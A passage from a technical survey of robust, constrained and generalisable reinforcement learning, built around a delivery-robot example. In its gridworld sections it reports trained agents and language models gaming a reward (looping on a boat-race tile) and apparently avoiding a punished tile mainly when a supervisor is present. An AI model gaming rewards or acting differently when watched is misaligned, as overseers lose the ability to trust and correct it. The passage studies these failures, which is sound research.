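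Russel and colleagues' algorithm puts a Lagrange multiplier on the limit, simulates trips in the worst environment and adjusts the policy after each trip. If it used two worst environments, one for return and one for harm, it would need two sets of trips. They point out that a single real trip produces both the reward and the harm, so they evaluate both in one environment. The designer selects that environment by giving priority to either return or harm.

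This shortcut changes the problem. If return has priority, the algorithm simulates the sticky site, where the robot never falls, so the robot learns to always take the short path. It then falls on 10% of its trips at a damp site, twice the limit. If harm has priority, the algorithm simulates the damp site and finds the right policy, but it overstates the worst-case return as 8.5. The second choice is safer, but the algorithm Russel and colleagues published searches for the environment with the lowest return.

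They tested it on one problem, in which a shop orders stock to meet random demand. The version with a limit earned more on average than the robust version without one. A limit can't raise the best achievable worst-case return, so this gain probably comes from the training or from the way they measured return. They plotted only returns, so we can't tell whether the policy stayed within its limit.

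Later work kept the same goal but changed the search method. *Lyapunov Robust Constrained-MDPs* (2021) restates the goal as the best worst-case return with the constraints met in all possible situations, and also requires stability. *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a contamination set, in which the next state can be anything with a small fixed probability and otherwise follows the model. A contamination of 3% would raise the worst-case fall rate at a dry site from 2% to 4.9%, just inside the limit.

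In another line of work, the adversary targets the whole Lagrangian, which is the return minus a penalty for exceeding the limit. Bossens and Nitanda (2025), in *Mirror Descent Policy Optimisation for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, take this objective from *Robust Lagrangian and Adversarial Policy Gradient for Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023). Their method repeatedly changes the policy in a small step that favours actions with better estimated values, moves the transition probabilities towards the worst Lagrangian value, and then adjusts the penalty weight according to the harm in that environment. They prove convergence rates for the Lagrangian and report better penalised returns than earlier methods, both on average and in the worst case.

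If one adversary chose the environment and the penalty together, as in the worst-case view, the problem would be the same as the robust constrained MDP. But the algorithm chooses them in turn, which can go wrong, as the robot example shows. While the penalty is close to zero, the adversary chooses the sticky site, because 8.5 is less than 9. The robot never falls there, so the penalty stays low and the robot keeps taking the short path. The adversary would choose the damp site only if the penalty exceeded 5. The updates can therefore settle on a policy that breaks the limit at damp sites.

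Two adversaries would avoid this trap. In their overview of the field, Bossens and Nitanda list a 2024 method by Sun and colleagues that searches separately for the worst return and the worst harm. They also assume only that each environment has some policy that keeps strictly within the limits, which is weaker than the problem requires. The site with one icy path meets this assumption because each possibility has a safe path, but no single policy is safe in both.

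In *Fuz-RL*, Wan, Yang and colleagues (2026) write out the worst cases for reward and harm correctly and claim to solve the problem without an adversary. Their method disturbs the state at several strengths, estimates the value after each disturbance and combines the estimates using a Choquet integral, a kind of average that can give extra weight to bad outcomes. They prove that this is equivalent to the robust constrained MDP, but the theorem assumes the permitted weightings already include both worst cases.

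The implementation doesn't match the theorem either. A neural network produces the weights through a softmax function, which makes them add up to 1. The extra weight on bad outcomes is therefore zero, and the integral becomes an ordinary weighted average. The network also learns its weights by predicting observed results, not by looking for the worst ones. Wan and colleagues' method had a higher return than RAMU in 30 of 36 comparisons but fewer violations in only 19. Averaging over disturbances may be a useful training technique, but these results don't support the claimed equivalence.

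### Safety first, then reward

The robust constrained MDP limits an expected total. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Dual Robustness* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2023) instead requires safety at every step, and presents its method as a framework that unifies safe and robust RL. Its model is a constrained two-player game. At each step the agent chooses an action $u$ and an adversary chooses a disturbance $a$, such as a push, and together these determine the next state. A function $h(x)$ is zero or positive if the state $x$ is acceptable, and negative if it isn't.

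The agent must be able to stay safe in the future, as well as being in an acceptable state now. Suppose the delivery robot needs 1 metre to stop on a dry floor and 3 metres on a wet one. If it is travelling at full speed 2 metres from a staircase, it hasn't broken any rule, but on a wet floor it can no longer avoid the fall. The robust invariant set is the set of states from which some policy can keep the agent safe whatever the adversary does. At full speed, this set contains only positions at least 3 metres from the staircase. An agent that ignores disturbances would classify 2 metres as safe.

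The game needs two policies. The safety policy finds the set by maximising a safety value, the lowest level of $h$ that the agent will meet if it acts as safely as possible and the adversary does its worst. If $x'$ is the next state, this value satisfies

$$Q_h(x,u,a)=\min\Big\{h(x),\ \max_{u'}\min_{a'}Q_h(x',u',a')\Big\}.$$

Inside the set, the task policy maximises the worst-case return using only actions whose safety value stays at zero or above for every disturbance. Outside the set, it ignores reward and copies the safety policy, which is meant to minimise the violation. The robust constrained MDP has no such fallback for states from which the limit cannot be met.

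Li and colleagues alternate between improving a safety policy and a task policy. As the safety policy improves, the set of states it can protect grows, which gives the task policy more room to earn reward. They prove that both policies converge to the best ones, assuming that there are finitely many states and actions and that the current state and both players' actions determine the next state. Their deep RL version, DRAC, replaces the exact calculations with neural networks, including one for an adversary that attacks safety and one for an adversary that attacks the return.

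They tested DRAC on three simulated tasks:

- In CartPole, the agent pushes a cart to a target while keeping a pole nearly upright, and the adversary can push with up to half the agent's force.
- In RacingCar, a car follows a track and must stay between two boundaries.
- In Walker2D, a two-legged figure walks as far as it can while keeping its torso within limits on angle and height, and the adversary pushes its torso and feet.

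Li and colleagues tested each task with no adversary, with an adversary that attacks safety, and with one that attacks the return. Only DRAC and a simpler version without the return adversary stayed safe in every case. Two earlier safe RL methods stayed safe without disturbances but not under attack, even though one of them computed an invariant set, because it assumed there would be no disturbances. A robust RL method with a bonus for safe behaviour often violated the safety constraints, even with no adversary. DRAC also achieved higher returns than the simpler version, and higher returns than the two safe RL methods when there were no disturbances.

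These results support treating attacks on reward and attacks on safety separately. They are weaker evidence that DRAC is safe under any disturbance, because both adversaries in the tests came from DRAC's own training. A new adversary trained against the finished policy might have exposed weaknesses that these two did not. Li and colleagues report the results as curves over five random seeds. DRAC could also violate the safety constraints while it was learning.

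The framework also forbids any chance of a violation, however small, so it would rule out the short path even at a dry site. This may be the right standard for a staircase, but where falls are minor, it means giving up 1.8 per trip to prevent a fall on 2% of trips.

### Shields built from uncertain models

A shield blocks or replaces unsafe actions before the agent carries them out, so it can apply a probability limit without waiting for the agent to learn it. A shield normally requires exact transition probabilities. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) constructs one from data in three steps.

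1. They sample every action in every state in a simulator, and compute an interval for each transition probability. With high confidence, all the intervals contain the true values.
2. For each state, they compute an upper bound on the chance of ever breaking the safety rule, assuming that the agent acts as safely as possible and an adversary picks the worst probabilities in the intervals.
3. They give the agent a budget, the probability of a violation that it may still use up. Each action comes with a budget for every possible next state. No state's budget may be below its bound from step 2, and the worst-case average of the new budgets may not exceed the current one.

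For example, suppose the robot is allowed at most a 5% chance of falling during a shift, and each trip on the short path has a known 2% chance of a fall. If the robot doesn't fall on its first short trip, it has a budget of about 3.1% left, because $0.02\times1+0.98\times0.031\approx0.05$. A second safe trip leaves about 1.1%. The robot may then take the short path a third time with a probability of about 54%, after which it must take the long path for the rest of the shift.

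Every policy that the shield permits keeps the chance of a violation within the original budget, provided that the true probabilities lie in the intervals. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues also prove that, for every safe policy in the uncertain model, the shield permits one that earns nearly as much, or just as much if the bounds in step 2 are exact. The safety guarantee applies during training as well as afterwards, which they argue Lagrangian methods for robust constrained MDPs can't provide because those methods discourage violations instead of blocking them.

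The guarantee reduces the return when data are scarce. Suppose the limit is 5% per trip and the site is in fact dry, but the operator knows only how often the robot fell in a trial. With a 95% interval for the fall rate, the shield would have these effects:

| Trial trips | Falls in the trial | Top of the interval | Largest share of trips on the short path | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
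| 10 | 0 | 31% | 16% | 8.29 |
| 100 | 2 | 7.0% | 71% | 9.28 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 3.1% | 100% | 9.8 |

After ten trials without a fall, a shield based only on the estimated rate would permit the short path on every trip. But at a damp site the robot has a 35% chance of completing ten trials without falling, and it would then fall at twice the permitted rate.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared robust shields with shields based on point estimates in two versions each of a media-streaming problem, a grid with bombs, and Pacman, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. The robust shields met the required safety level wherever the researchers could construct them, while the shields based on point estimates often failed with small or moderate samples. The robust shields earned less reward with few samples, but approached the result for a fully known model as the samples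 increased. In a version of Pacman where actions sometimes go wrong, small samples left the intervals so wide that no shield could meet the required safety level.

However, not all the safety levels were demanding. In four of the six versions, the agent had to satisfy the rule with a probability of only 50%. The strictest version required 99%, but Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimated success from 15 test episodes and averaged over three random seeds, which is too few to check a figure that high. For strict limits, the main support is therefore the proof.

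The proof needs a lot of data. The Pacman shield ignores the coins and tracks only the position and direction of Pacman and the ghost, but it still has 4,624 states. Taking 20,000 samples in each state would require over 90 million samples for every action. A simulator can provide them, but then the intervals describe the simulator rather than the real environment. A robot collecting the samples on a real floor would risk the falls that the shield is meant to prevent.

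### Where new environments would fit

These designs combine robustness with safety, and their experiments test disturbances, altered dynamics or errors in estimated probabilities. They address generalisation only through the uncertainty set. If the set contains the true transition probabilities of a new site, the limit holds there without further training. A shield built from data from dry sites only gives no such assurance at a wet site, because collecting more samples only narrows the intervals around the dry sites' probabilities.

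Keeping the parts separate does allow a designer to treat new sites differently for reward and for harm. If $\mathcal{C}$ is the set of contexts in which the robot might work, the designer could ask for

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{c\sim\rho_{\text{test}}}\big[J(\pi,P_c)\big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \max_{c\in\mathcal{C}}\ J_C(\pi,P_c)\le\kappa,$$

with $\pi$ learned only from training contexts. For dry, damp and wet sites in equal numbers, this is the earlier problem with a 5% limit at every site, where the best policy without a floor test averages 8.10. The robust constrained MDP would apply the worst case to the return as well and keep that robot on the long path, for a return of 8.

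Robust shielding could in principle solve this version, since it uses the worst case only for safety and lets the agent maximise its ordinary expected return. The designer would widen the intervals to cover every site, add the floor test result to the state, and train the agent on a mixture of sites. The shield would then permit the short path on every trip at dry sites and on half the trips at damp sites. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues did not test this extension in their experiments, and the return at new sites would still depend on how well the agent had learned from the training sites.

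It would also require the robot to recognise which state it is in. The proof assumes that the shield receives the correct safety-relevant state, such as the positions of Pacman and the ghost. In an unfamiliar building, a sensor might report a wet floor as dry. The shield would then apply the dry-floor limits, and the robot could fall on 30% of its trips even if the shield blocked every action it should have, given its input.

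## The view that the three should stay separate problems

A designer who writes the wrong reward or cost can mislead an agent as badly as a faulty sensor can. Sceptics of a common framework think such mistakes need different remedies from uncertainty about the environment, such as an unfamiliar floor, and that merging the fields would hide this difference. They also argue that "safety" refers to several mathematical objects, and that generalisation needs assumptions that robustness does not. They support these claims with papers written for other purposes.

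### Wrong rewards and changed conditions

In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) built a set of test environments in which an agent moves around a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells. In each environment, the agent learns from a reward function $R$, and the researchers evaluate it with a performance function $R^*$, which captures what they want and which the agent never observes. An environment poses a robustness problem if the two functions are identical and a specification problem if they differ.

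The lava world is a robustness problem because the reward stays correct while the conditions change after training. The agent has to cross a bridge over a lava lake to reach a goal worth 50, and each step has a reward of −1. Leike and colleagues trained two standard deep RL algorithms, A2C and Rainbow, for a million steps each, then shifted the bridge by one cell. A2C then averaged −78.5 per episode and Rainbow averaged −72.5. Some agents ran straight at the lava, and others bumped into the same wall until the episode ended.

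The boat race is a specification problem. The agent should sail clockwise around a track, and it earns 3 each time it enters an arrow tile in the right direction. But it can step back and forth on a single arrow tile. Each round trip earns 3 and loses 2 for the two steps, and over an episode this adds up to as much reward as sailing around the track. Both algorithms learned to step back and forth, which scores nothing under $R^*$ because $R^*$ measures net progress around the track.

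Leike and colleagues argue that robustness problems, unlike specification problems, are self-correcting. An agent that copes better with a shifted bridge earns more reward, so it has an incentive to become robust, but it has no incentive to correct a faulty reward. They therefore suggest that safety research give specification problems higher priority.

Worst-case training can also fail to protect against a faulty reward. Suppose that each fall of the delivery robot destroys goods worth 20, and the operator left this out of the reward. At the damp site, the short path then has a true return of 7 instead of the recorded 9, so the robot should take the long path, which returns 8. If the operator allows for an error of up to 1 in each path's return, the uncertainty set doesn't contain the true return. If the operator allows for an error of up to 2, the set does contain it, but the robot still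 takes the short path because its worst case is 7 and the long path's is 6. The robot switches only if the operator knows which path's return might be wrong. With an error of up to 2 on the short path and none on the long one, the worst cases are 7 and 8, so the robot takes the long path. If the recorded reward was right, this caution makes the robot's return 1 lower on every trip.

Defenders of unification can reply that a larger set of rewards is still an uncertainty set, which the general-utility formula can include. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) applies this idea to reward hacking, in which an agent exploits flaws in its reward. The adversary may choose any true reward that has a given correlation with the recorded one, and training maximises the worst-case return. This improved worst-case rewards in five test environments. But someone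 still has to choose the correlation, and a high one can be misleading. In the robot example, the recorded and true rewards have a correlation of about 0.95 across damp-site trips divided equally between the two paths, yet they rank the paths in opposite orders. A designer who assumed a correlation of 0.99 would exclude the true reward from the set.

The boundary between robustness and specification problems also depends on how researchers define the hidden score, $R^*$. In another gridworld, the agent can drink whisky for a reward of 5 on its way to a gold coin worth 50, but the whisky makes 90% of its later actions random. Leike and colleagues call this a robustness problem because $R$ and $R^*$ are the same. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) uses a version of this game in which $R^*$ excludes the 5 for the whisky. That makes it a specification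 problem, although the danger to the agent is the same.

More importantly, the boundary doesn't separate the three research fields, because Leike and colleagues place distributional shift, adversaries and safe exploration together under robustness. In their test of safe exploration, the agent must reach a goal on an island without touching the water, and it receives its distance from the water as a safety signal. Neither algorithm used the signal, and both stepped into the water more than 100 times while learning. The gridworlds give a good reason to treat a wrong reward as a separate problem, but not to separate robust, safe and generalisable RL.

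Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, provide newer evidence on self-correction. They turned the gridworlds into text and used RL to train language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on the observed reward. In the lava world, scores rose steadily in both training and validation. In the boat race, the models learned to step back and forth. The two largest earned an observed reward of about 22 but a hidden score near 0, out of a possible 50 or so.

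The island was an exception. It is a robustness problem, but most of the models learned to head for the water. Both the water and the goal end the episode, and ending it quickly avoids the penalty of −1 for each further step. Only one run of the largest model learned to reach the goal reliably. An incentive to become robust therefore does not guarantee that training will succeed.

Çağatan and Zhao blame the boat race failure on exploration, because the models settled on stepping back and forth before they had tried a full lap. But more exploration might not have helped much. Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a larger model that they tested without any training on the task, completed laps and had a hidden score of 48.4. Its observed reward was only 24.1, barely more than the trained models earned without completing any laps, so an algorithm that learns only from the observed reward has almost no basis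 for preferring laps.

### Several kinds of limit

Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez find four meanings of "safe RL" in the literature: consistent performance, staying within constraints, having the right objective, and accepting human intervention. Their own definition combines all four, and they say it also covers robust RL. A framework for safety in this sense would have to include almost everything. Sceptics can add that even the narrow sense, staying within constraints, covers several different problems.

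Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, compare seven formulations. The main difference is whether the limit applies to the expected total cost, to the probability of ever failing, or to every single step. Ten trips on the short path show how far these measures can diverge:

| Ten trips on the short path | Dry site | Damp site | Wet site |
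|---|---|---|---|
| Expected number of falls | 0.2 | 1 | 3 |
| Probability of at least one fall | 18% | 65% | 97% |
| Probability of a fall on each trip | 2% | 10% | 30% |

A per-step limit can cap the expected cost of each step, as in the last row, or require every step to be safe with certainty.

Wachi and colleagues say that one formulation can be transformed into another if, for every limit in the first, some limit in the second permits exactly the same policies. They report three main relations between formulations.

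- A limit on the expected number of unsafe steps also limits the probability of any unsafe step, because that probability is never higher than the expected number. The reverse is false. With a limit of 0.19, ten short trips at a dry site pass the test on probability but fail the test on the expected number.
- A limit on the total cost that must hold with certainty can become a limit on every step. The threshold at each step is the budget that remains. If the robot may do 3 units of damage and has already done 1, its next step may do at most 2.
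- A limit on the expected total cost can become a limit on the expected cost of each step.

The third relation doesn't hold if the thresholds are fixed in advance. Suppose the robot makes two trips at a damp site and the operator allows an expected total of 0.1 falls. The robot may take the short path on either trip, but not on both. To permit either choice, the threshold for each trip must be at least 0.1, but those thresholds also permit the short path on both trips, for an expected total of 0.2. Wachi and colleagues' proof avoids this only because its thresholds depend on the costs the policy has already incurred, so they differ between policies.

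Defenders of a common framework have a better conversion in the other direction. If the state can include a record of the past, a constrained MDP, which limits expected totals, can express all seven formulations. To limit the probability of failure, the designer records whether the robot has failed and assigns a cost of 1 to the first failure only, so that the expected total equals the probability of failure. To require safety at every step with certainty, the designer assigns a cost of 1 to each violation and sets the limit to 0. To limit the expected cost of each step, the designer defines a separate cost for each step. A constrained MDP cannot represent a limit on the variance of the return, because variance involves the square of an expected value.

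These conversions make the problem harder to solve. With a limit of 0, Slater's condition fails. A separate cost for each step of a 100-step task requires 100 Lagrange multipliers. Wachi and colleagues note that methods that guarantee safety during training typically use per-step limits, whereas methods for cumulative limits usually aim for safety only once training has converged. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other physical systems, reports that methods with a Lagrange multiplier kept to expected-cost limits more consistently than a well-known alternative in Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks. Neither approach guarantees safety on any individual run. The sceptics are right that different limits need different algorithms, but this doesn't show that the limits need different formal models.

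### What environments must share

The operator needs only a set of environments to define a robust policy. Kirk and colleagues pointed out that expecting good results in new environments also requires an assumption about how those environments resemble the training ones. Malik, Li and Ravikumar prove in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* (2021) that even a close resemblance may not be enough.

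They consider tasks with $H$ steps and a total reward between 0 and 1. Their condition, Weak Proximity, has three parts:

- all the environments have the same states and actions;
- for any state and action, the rewards in two environments differ by at most $\xi_r$, and the probabilities of any set of next states differ by at most $\xi_{tr}$;
- some single policy, judged from the starting state, comes within $\alpha$ of the best return in every environment.

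If $\xi_r$ and $\xi_{tr}$ are much smaller than $1/H$, generalisation is easy. The return of any policy changes by at most $H(\xi_r+\xi_{tr})$ between environments, so a policy that works well in one environment works well in all of them. For example, in a 100-step task with identical transitions and reward differences of at most 0.0001, the return changes by at most 0.01.

Differences of about $1/H$ can make the problem exponentially hard. Theorem 1 states that some distributions of environments satisfy Weak Proximity with $\xi_r$ of order $1/H$, $\xi_{tr}=0$ and $\alpha=0$, and yet any algorithm needs a number of queries of order at least

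$$\min\{|A|^H,\,2^d\}$$

to find, with probability at least one half, a policy whose average return is within 1/4 of the best linear policy's. Here $|A|$ is the number of actions, $d$ is the number of features that describe each state and action, and a linear policy chooses actions by a weighted sum of those features. Each query shows the reward and the next state for any state and action the algorithm selects. Sampling new environments is free, and each environment is easy to solve on its own.

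The proof constructs such a distribution from a tree.

1. At each state the agent goes left or right, and after $H$ levels it reaches one of the tree's endpoints. One endpoint, chosen at random, is the secret destination.
2. The lower half of the tree consists of $2^{H/2-1}$ separate branches, one of which contains the secret destination.
3. In every environment, the route to the secret destination earns a total of 1. Every other branch also has one route that earns 1. This route is in the same position in all of those branches, but the position changes from one environment to the next.

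In a single environment, the agent can pick any branch, search its first few levels until it finds a reward, and follow the rewards to the end. It earns the maximum reward of 1, but almost certainly by a route that earns next to nothing in other environments. To generalise, it has to find the branch with the secret destination, which it can only do by testing the branches one by one, and there are about 560 trillion of them when $H=100$.

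This argument supports an exponent of $H/2$ rather than the theorem's $H$, because once the agent has found the rewarded route in one branch, it can check each of the other branches with a single query. The number of queries is still exponential in $H$.

Malik and colleagues also identify a sufficient condition, which they call Strong Proximity. It requires the shared policy to be nearly optimal from every state, not only from the start. The tree violates this condition because the best route from a state in a wrong branch changes with the environment. Under Strong Proximity, with deterministic transitions that are the same in every environment, their algorithm needs only a polynomial number of queries. That number can still be large. For a task with ten steps and two actions, their formula gives about 67,000 sampled environments at each step to come within 0.1 of the best average return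 with 95% confidence, even if the shared policy is exactly optimal.

The same example provides a reply to the sceptics. In the tree, the route to the secret destination has a return of 1 in every environment, so it is also the best worst-case policy. Any policy within 1/4 of the best worst-case return must have an average return of at least 3/4. Finding a policy with that average is the hard part of the example, so robust RL would need just as many queries. Robust RL looks easier because textbook robust MDPs assume that the operator already knows the rewards and transitions of every environment in the set. The sceptics are therefore comparing a known model with one that the agent has to learn. For environments outside the set, a robust policy, like any other, needs an assumption about how they resemble the environments in it.

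### Writing down costs for language-model agents

All of these formulations assume that someone can specify the cost. This is feasible when harm is a physical event that a simulator can count. *Physical AI* describes SafeVLA, which applies cost limits when training models to turn images and instructions into robot actions. It reduced total safety costs while maintaining task success. When an agent writes emails or code, the harmfulness of an action often depends on facts outside the text.

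*Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (2025) shows that the constrained MDP itself can be applied to language models. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of a word). The paper proposes learning the constraints from demonstrations, arguing that human language already reflects them. This avoids writing a formula for incitement, for example. But an agent that can run programs or send messages may take actions that no demonstration covers.

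A learned score can also be wrong, and training tends to exploit its errors. Çağatan and Zhao note that a language model trained with a reward model, which predicts human preferences, often learns to get high scores for undesirable answers. Costs have the same weakness. Suppose a damp site has two short paths, each with a 10% chance of a fall, but the operator's camera covers only one. The robot can meet a 5% limit on recorded falls by always taking the other path, even though it would fall on about 10% of trips.

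Çağatan and Zhao's results include a similar case. In the absent supervisor gridworld, the shortest route crosses a tile that carries a punishment of 30. The punishment reduces the observed reward only when a supervisor is present, in half of the episodes, but it always reduces the hidden score. The agent can see whether the supervisor is there. The 14-billion-parameter model had an observed reward of about 40 and a hidden score of about 25. We would expect this gap of 15 from an agent that crosses the tile in every unsupervised episode. If the model had also crossed in every supervised episode, its observed reward could not have exceeded 35, so it had probably learned to avoid the tile mainly when supervised. In two of three runs, the 7-billion-parameter model had an observed reward of about 25 and a hidden score of about 10, which fits an agent that always crosses. The researchers had to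 stop training the larger model before it had fully converged, so its behaviour might have changed further.

Stating the goal in the prompt helps only partly. Çağatan and Zhao's prompts normally left out the purpose of each game, so some of the low scores may reflect confusion about the task. When they told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in the boat race, its hidden score rose from −9.1 to 22.0. Qwen3-235B-Thinking still did much better without that instruction.

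Even a correct cost can mislead researchers who look at it alone. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) tested whether scores from a model that interprets images could warn a driving agent before a collision, since the usual cost stays at zero until the crash. It found no evidence that the agents learned to anticipate collisions. Their costs fell largely because they drove shorter distances, and none completed the route.

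A cost limit can compensate for a wrong reward if the designer knows how the two are related. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) proves that a hard cap on the cost guarantees a bound on performance under the true objective. The proof relies on an equation specific to that gridworld, which was built with a known gap between the reward and the true objective. Developers of language-model agents usually discover such gaps only after the agent has exploited them.

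## Can the combined problem still be solved?

Even if the operator has the right reward, the right cost and a sensible uncertainty set, someone still has to compute a policy. Efficient methods exist for the constrained MDP and for the rectangular robust MDP, but each relies on a property that the combined problem lacks. Researchers have proposed several workarounds, but some have had to withdraw or weaken their guarantees.

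### Why each problem is manageable alone

A constrained MDP is a linear problem. The return and the total cost are both weighted sums of the policy's occupancy measure (how often it takes each action in each state). Blending the occupancy measures of two policies gives the occupancy measure of a third policy, which needs no memory. The achievable pairs of cost and return therefore form a convex set, meaning that the set contains the straight line between any two of its points. At the damp site, the set is the straight line joining a return of 8 with no falls to a return of 9 with 10% falls. Linear programming, the standard method for maximising a weighted sum under linear limits, finds the best point.

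Convexity also explains why a penalty can replace the constraint. With a fixed penalty weight $\xi$ on harm, the reward and cost combine into a single reward, $R(s,a)-\xi\,C(s,a)$, and the problem becomes an ordinary MDP. Under Slater's condition, the right weight makes the dual value equal the best return achievable within the limit, so the duality gap is zero.

A robust MDP lacks this linear structure, but rectangularity makes up for it. If the adversary may choose separately for each state and action, the best worst-case value of each state satisfies

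$$V(s)=\max_a\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}_{s,a}}\sum_{s'}P(s')\,V(s')\Big].$$

Dynamic programming starts from any guess for $V$ and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most $\gamma$. The adversary's problem at each step is small, because its choice in one state doesn't restrict its choices in others. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* shows that rectangularity is, in a precise sense, the weakest assumption under which dynamic programming works for robust MDPs.

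Neither method carries over to the robust constrained MDP, as Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues (2024) explain in *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form*. Dynamic programming can fail when there is a limit on total harm, because the risk that the agent may take in one state depends on the risks it takes in others. Linear programming fails because the worst case makes the problem non-convex. Prices don't reduce it to an ordinary MDP either. At a fixed price, the score of a policy is

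$$\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}J(\pi,P)-\xi\max_{P\in\mathcal{U}}J_C(\pi,P),$$

apart from a constant. The two worst cases may come from different environments, like the sticky and damp sites in the earlier example, so no single environment with a single reward gives this score.

### An example in which no price works

*Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a two-state problem to show that the duality gap can be positive. We can think of it as a machine that is either working or being serviced. At each working step, the policy can keep the machine running or request servicing. A request succeeds with an unknown probability $q$ between 0.25 and 0.75, and the machine returns to work after one step of servicing. The reward is 1 for each working step, and the operator requires a minimum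 amount of servicing, which is equivalent to a limit on harm with the sign reversed. The discount factor is 0.5, so the discounted times spent working and being serviced add up to 2.

The published numbers contain a mistake. Ma and colleagues set the minimum servicing time to 1, but a machine that calls at every opportunity can guarantee only 2/9. Their formula for the best policy would require the machine to call with a probability of 8. They also report that the optimum is 21/22 higher than the dual value (the value found by optimising over prices). This is impossible because, at any price, a policy that meets the requirement scores at least its own return, so the dual value can't be lower than the optimum.

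The paper's conclusion still holds if we lower the requirement. The figures below don't appear in the paper. We recalculated them using its discount factor and range for $q$, but with a minimum servicing time of 0.1.

Let $x$ be the probability that a working machine calls for service. The least working time occurs when calls succeed often ($q=0.75$), and the least servicing time when they succeed rarely ($q=0.25$). These worst cases are

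$$W=\frac{16}{8+3x},\qquad S=\frac{2x}{8+x}.$$

To guarantee a servicing time of 0.1, the machine must call with probability 8/19 (about 42%). Its guaranteed working time is then 19/11 (about 1.727), which is the true optimum.

With a Lagrange multiplier $\xi$ on the requirement, the score is $W+\xi(S-0.1)$. For every $\xi$, the best policy is to call either never or always. The two policies tie at $\xi$ of about 2.45, where each scores about 1.755. The best score is higher at any other $\xi$, so the dual value is about 1.755 and the duality gap is about 0.027.

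| Policy | Guaranteed working time | Guaranteed servicing time |
|---|---|---|
| Never call | 2 | 0 |
| Call 42% of the time | 1.727 | 0.1 |
| Always call | 1.455 | 0.222 |

We can see where the gap comes from by eliminating $x$, which gives

$$W=\frac{3}{1+S}-1.$$

This curve lies below the straight line between its two ends. Solving the dual problem gives the point on that line at $S=0.1$, but no policy of this kind reaches it. If the operator knew $q$, the curve would be the straight line $W=2-S$, because the machine is always either working or in servicing. The optimum and the dual value would then both be 1.9. When $q$ is uncertain, the line becomes a curve because the two guarantees come from different values of $q$.

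The gap is less than 2% of the optimum, but the effect on the policy is larger. If the price is slightly too low, the machine never calls and gets no servicing. If it is slightly too high, the machine always calls and its guaranteed working time is 1.455 instead of 1.727.

The machine has a duality gap, although Bossens and Nitanda state that Slater's condition implies a zero gap. It satisfies their condition because always calling guarantees more than twice the required servicing at every $q$. With their single adversary, which attacks the return and the penalty together, the dual value is 1.9, so the gap grows to about 0.17. At the Lagrange multiplier that produces this value, every policy has the same Lagrangian value, including the one that never calls. Their convergence rates for the Lagrangian may well be correct, but a good Lagrangian value doesn't ensure a good policy.

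### Drawing a policy at the start of each episode

The machine can reach the straight line if it picks a policy at random before each episode and keeps it until the end. Suppose it always calls in 45% of episodes and never calls in the rest. Its guaranteed servicing time is $0.45\times 2/9=0.1$, and its guaranteed working time is $0.55\times2+0.45\times1.455\approx1.755$, which equals the dual value, so the gap closes.

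Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Strong Duality*, prove that this works in general under Slater's condition, if the agent may draw from a set of deterministic policies. Their algorithm alternates between finding the best policy at the current price and adjusting the price. It then draws at random from all the policies it has found. For the machine, this algorithm would switch between never calling and always calling, and the final draw would approach the 45% mixture. (In their printed formula, the constraint has the wrong sign, so the formula as written penalises policies that meet the requirement.)

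Ma and colleagues object that this redefines the problem, because the classical version asks for one policy that may randomise at every step. In a known environment the distinction doesn't matter, since some step-by-step policy has the same occupancy measure as the draw. It does matter for the machine, where the draw gives the same working time as calling 37% of the time if $q=0.75$ but 42% if $q=0.25$, so no single step-by-step policy can match it at both values.

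Zhang and colleagues' result and the counterexample are therefore compatible, and an operator has to decide whether drawing a policy at random is acceptable. In the machine example, 55% of episodes include no servicing. If the requirement were a limit on falls, some shifts could be far more dangerous than others even if the average stayed within the limit. That variation might be acceptable for wear on a motor, but it is hard to justify for people who work only one of those shifts.

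The method can also be too strict. Zhang and colleagues score a random choice of policy by averaging each policy's worst case, even if those worst cases can't occur together. In the earlier example with one icy path out of two, a robot that picks a path at random falls on 15% of its trips wherever the ice is, but averaging the separate worst cases gives 30%.

Closing the gap doesn't make the problem easy to solve, because the algorithm still has to find the best policy for each value of the Lagrange multiplier. Zhang and colleagues show that the usual iteration, which picks the best action in each state from current value estimates, can't do this for general uncertainty sets. It does work for contamination sets.

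Changing the policy gradually doesn't solve this problem either. Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues prove that with only two environments, the change that improves the return in one can cancel the change that reduces harm in the other, so the search stops at a poor policy. With a discount factor of 0.9, the score that weighs return against harm can be about 1.7 worse than the best possible, where each total cost is at most 10.

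### Methods that do without prices

Kitamura, Kozuno and colleagues propose to treat the return as another limit, which they call the epigraph form. The operator guesses a target return $y$ and looks for the policy that minimises the larger of two shortfalls:

$$\min_\pi\max\Big\{y-\min_{P\in\mathcal{U}}J(\pi,P),\ \max_{P\in\mathcal{U}}J_C(\pi,P)-\kappa\Big\}.$$

If the answer is zero or less, some policy meets both the target and the limit, so the operator raises the target. Otherwise the operator lowers it. Each guess halves the remaining range. For the machine, targets of 1 and 1.5 are achievable, 1.75 isn't, and 1.625 is. The guesses converge to 1.727.

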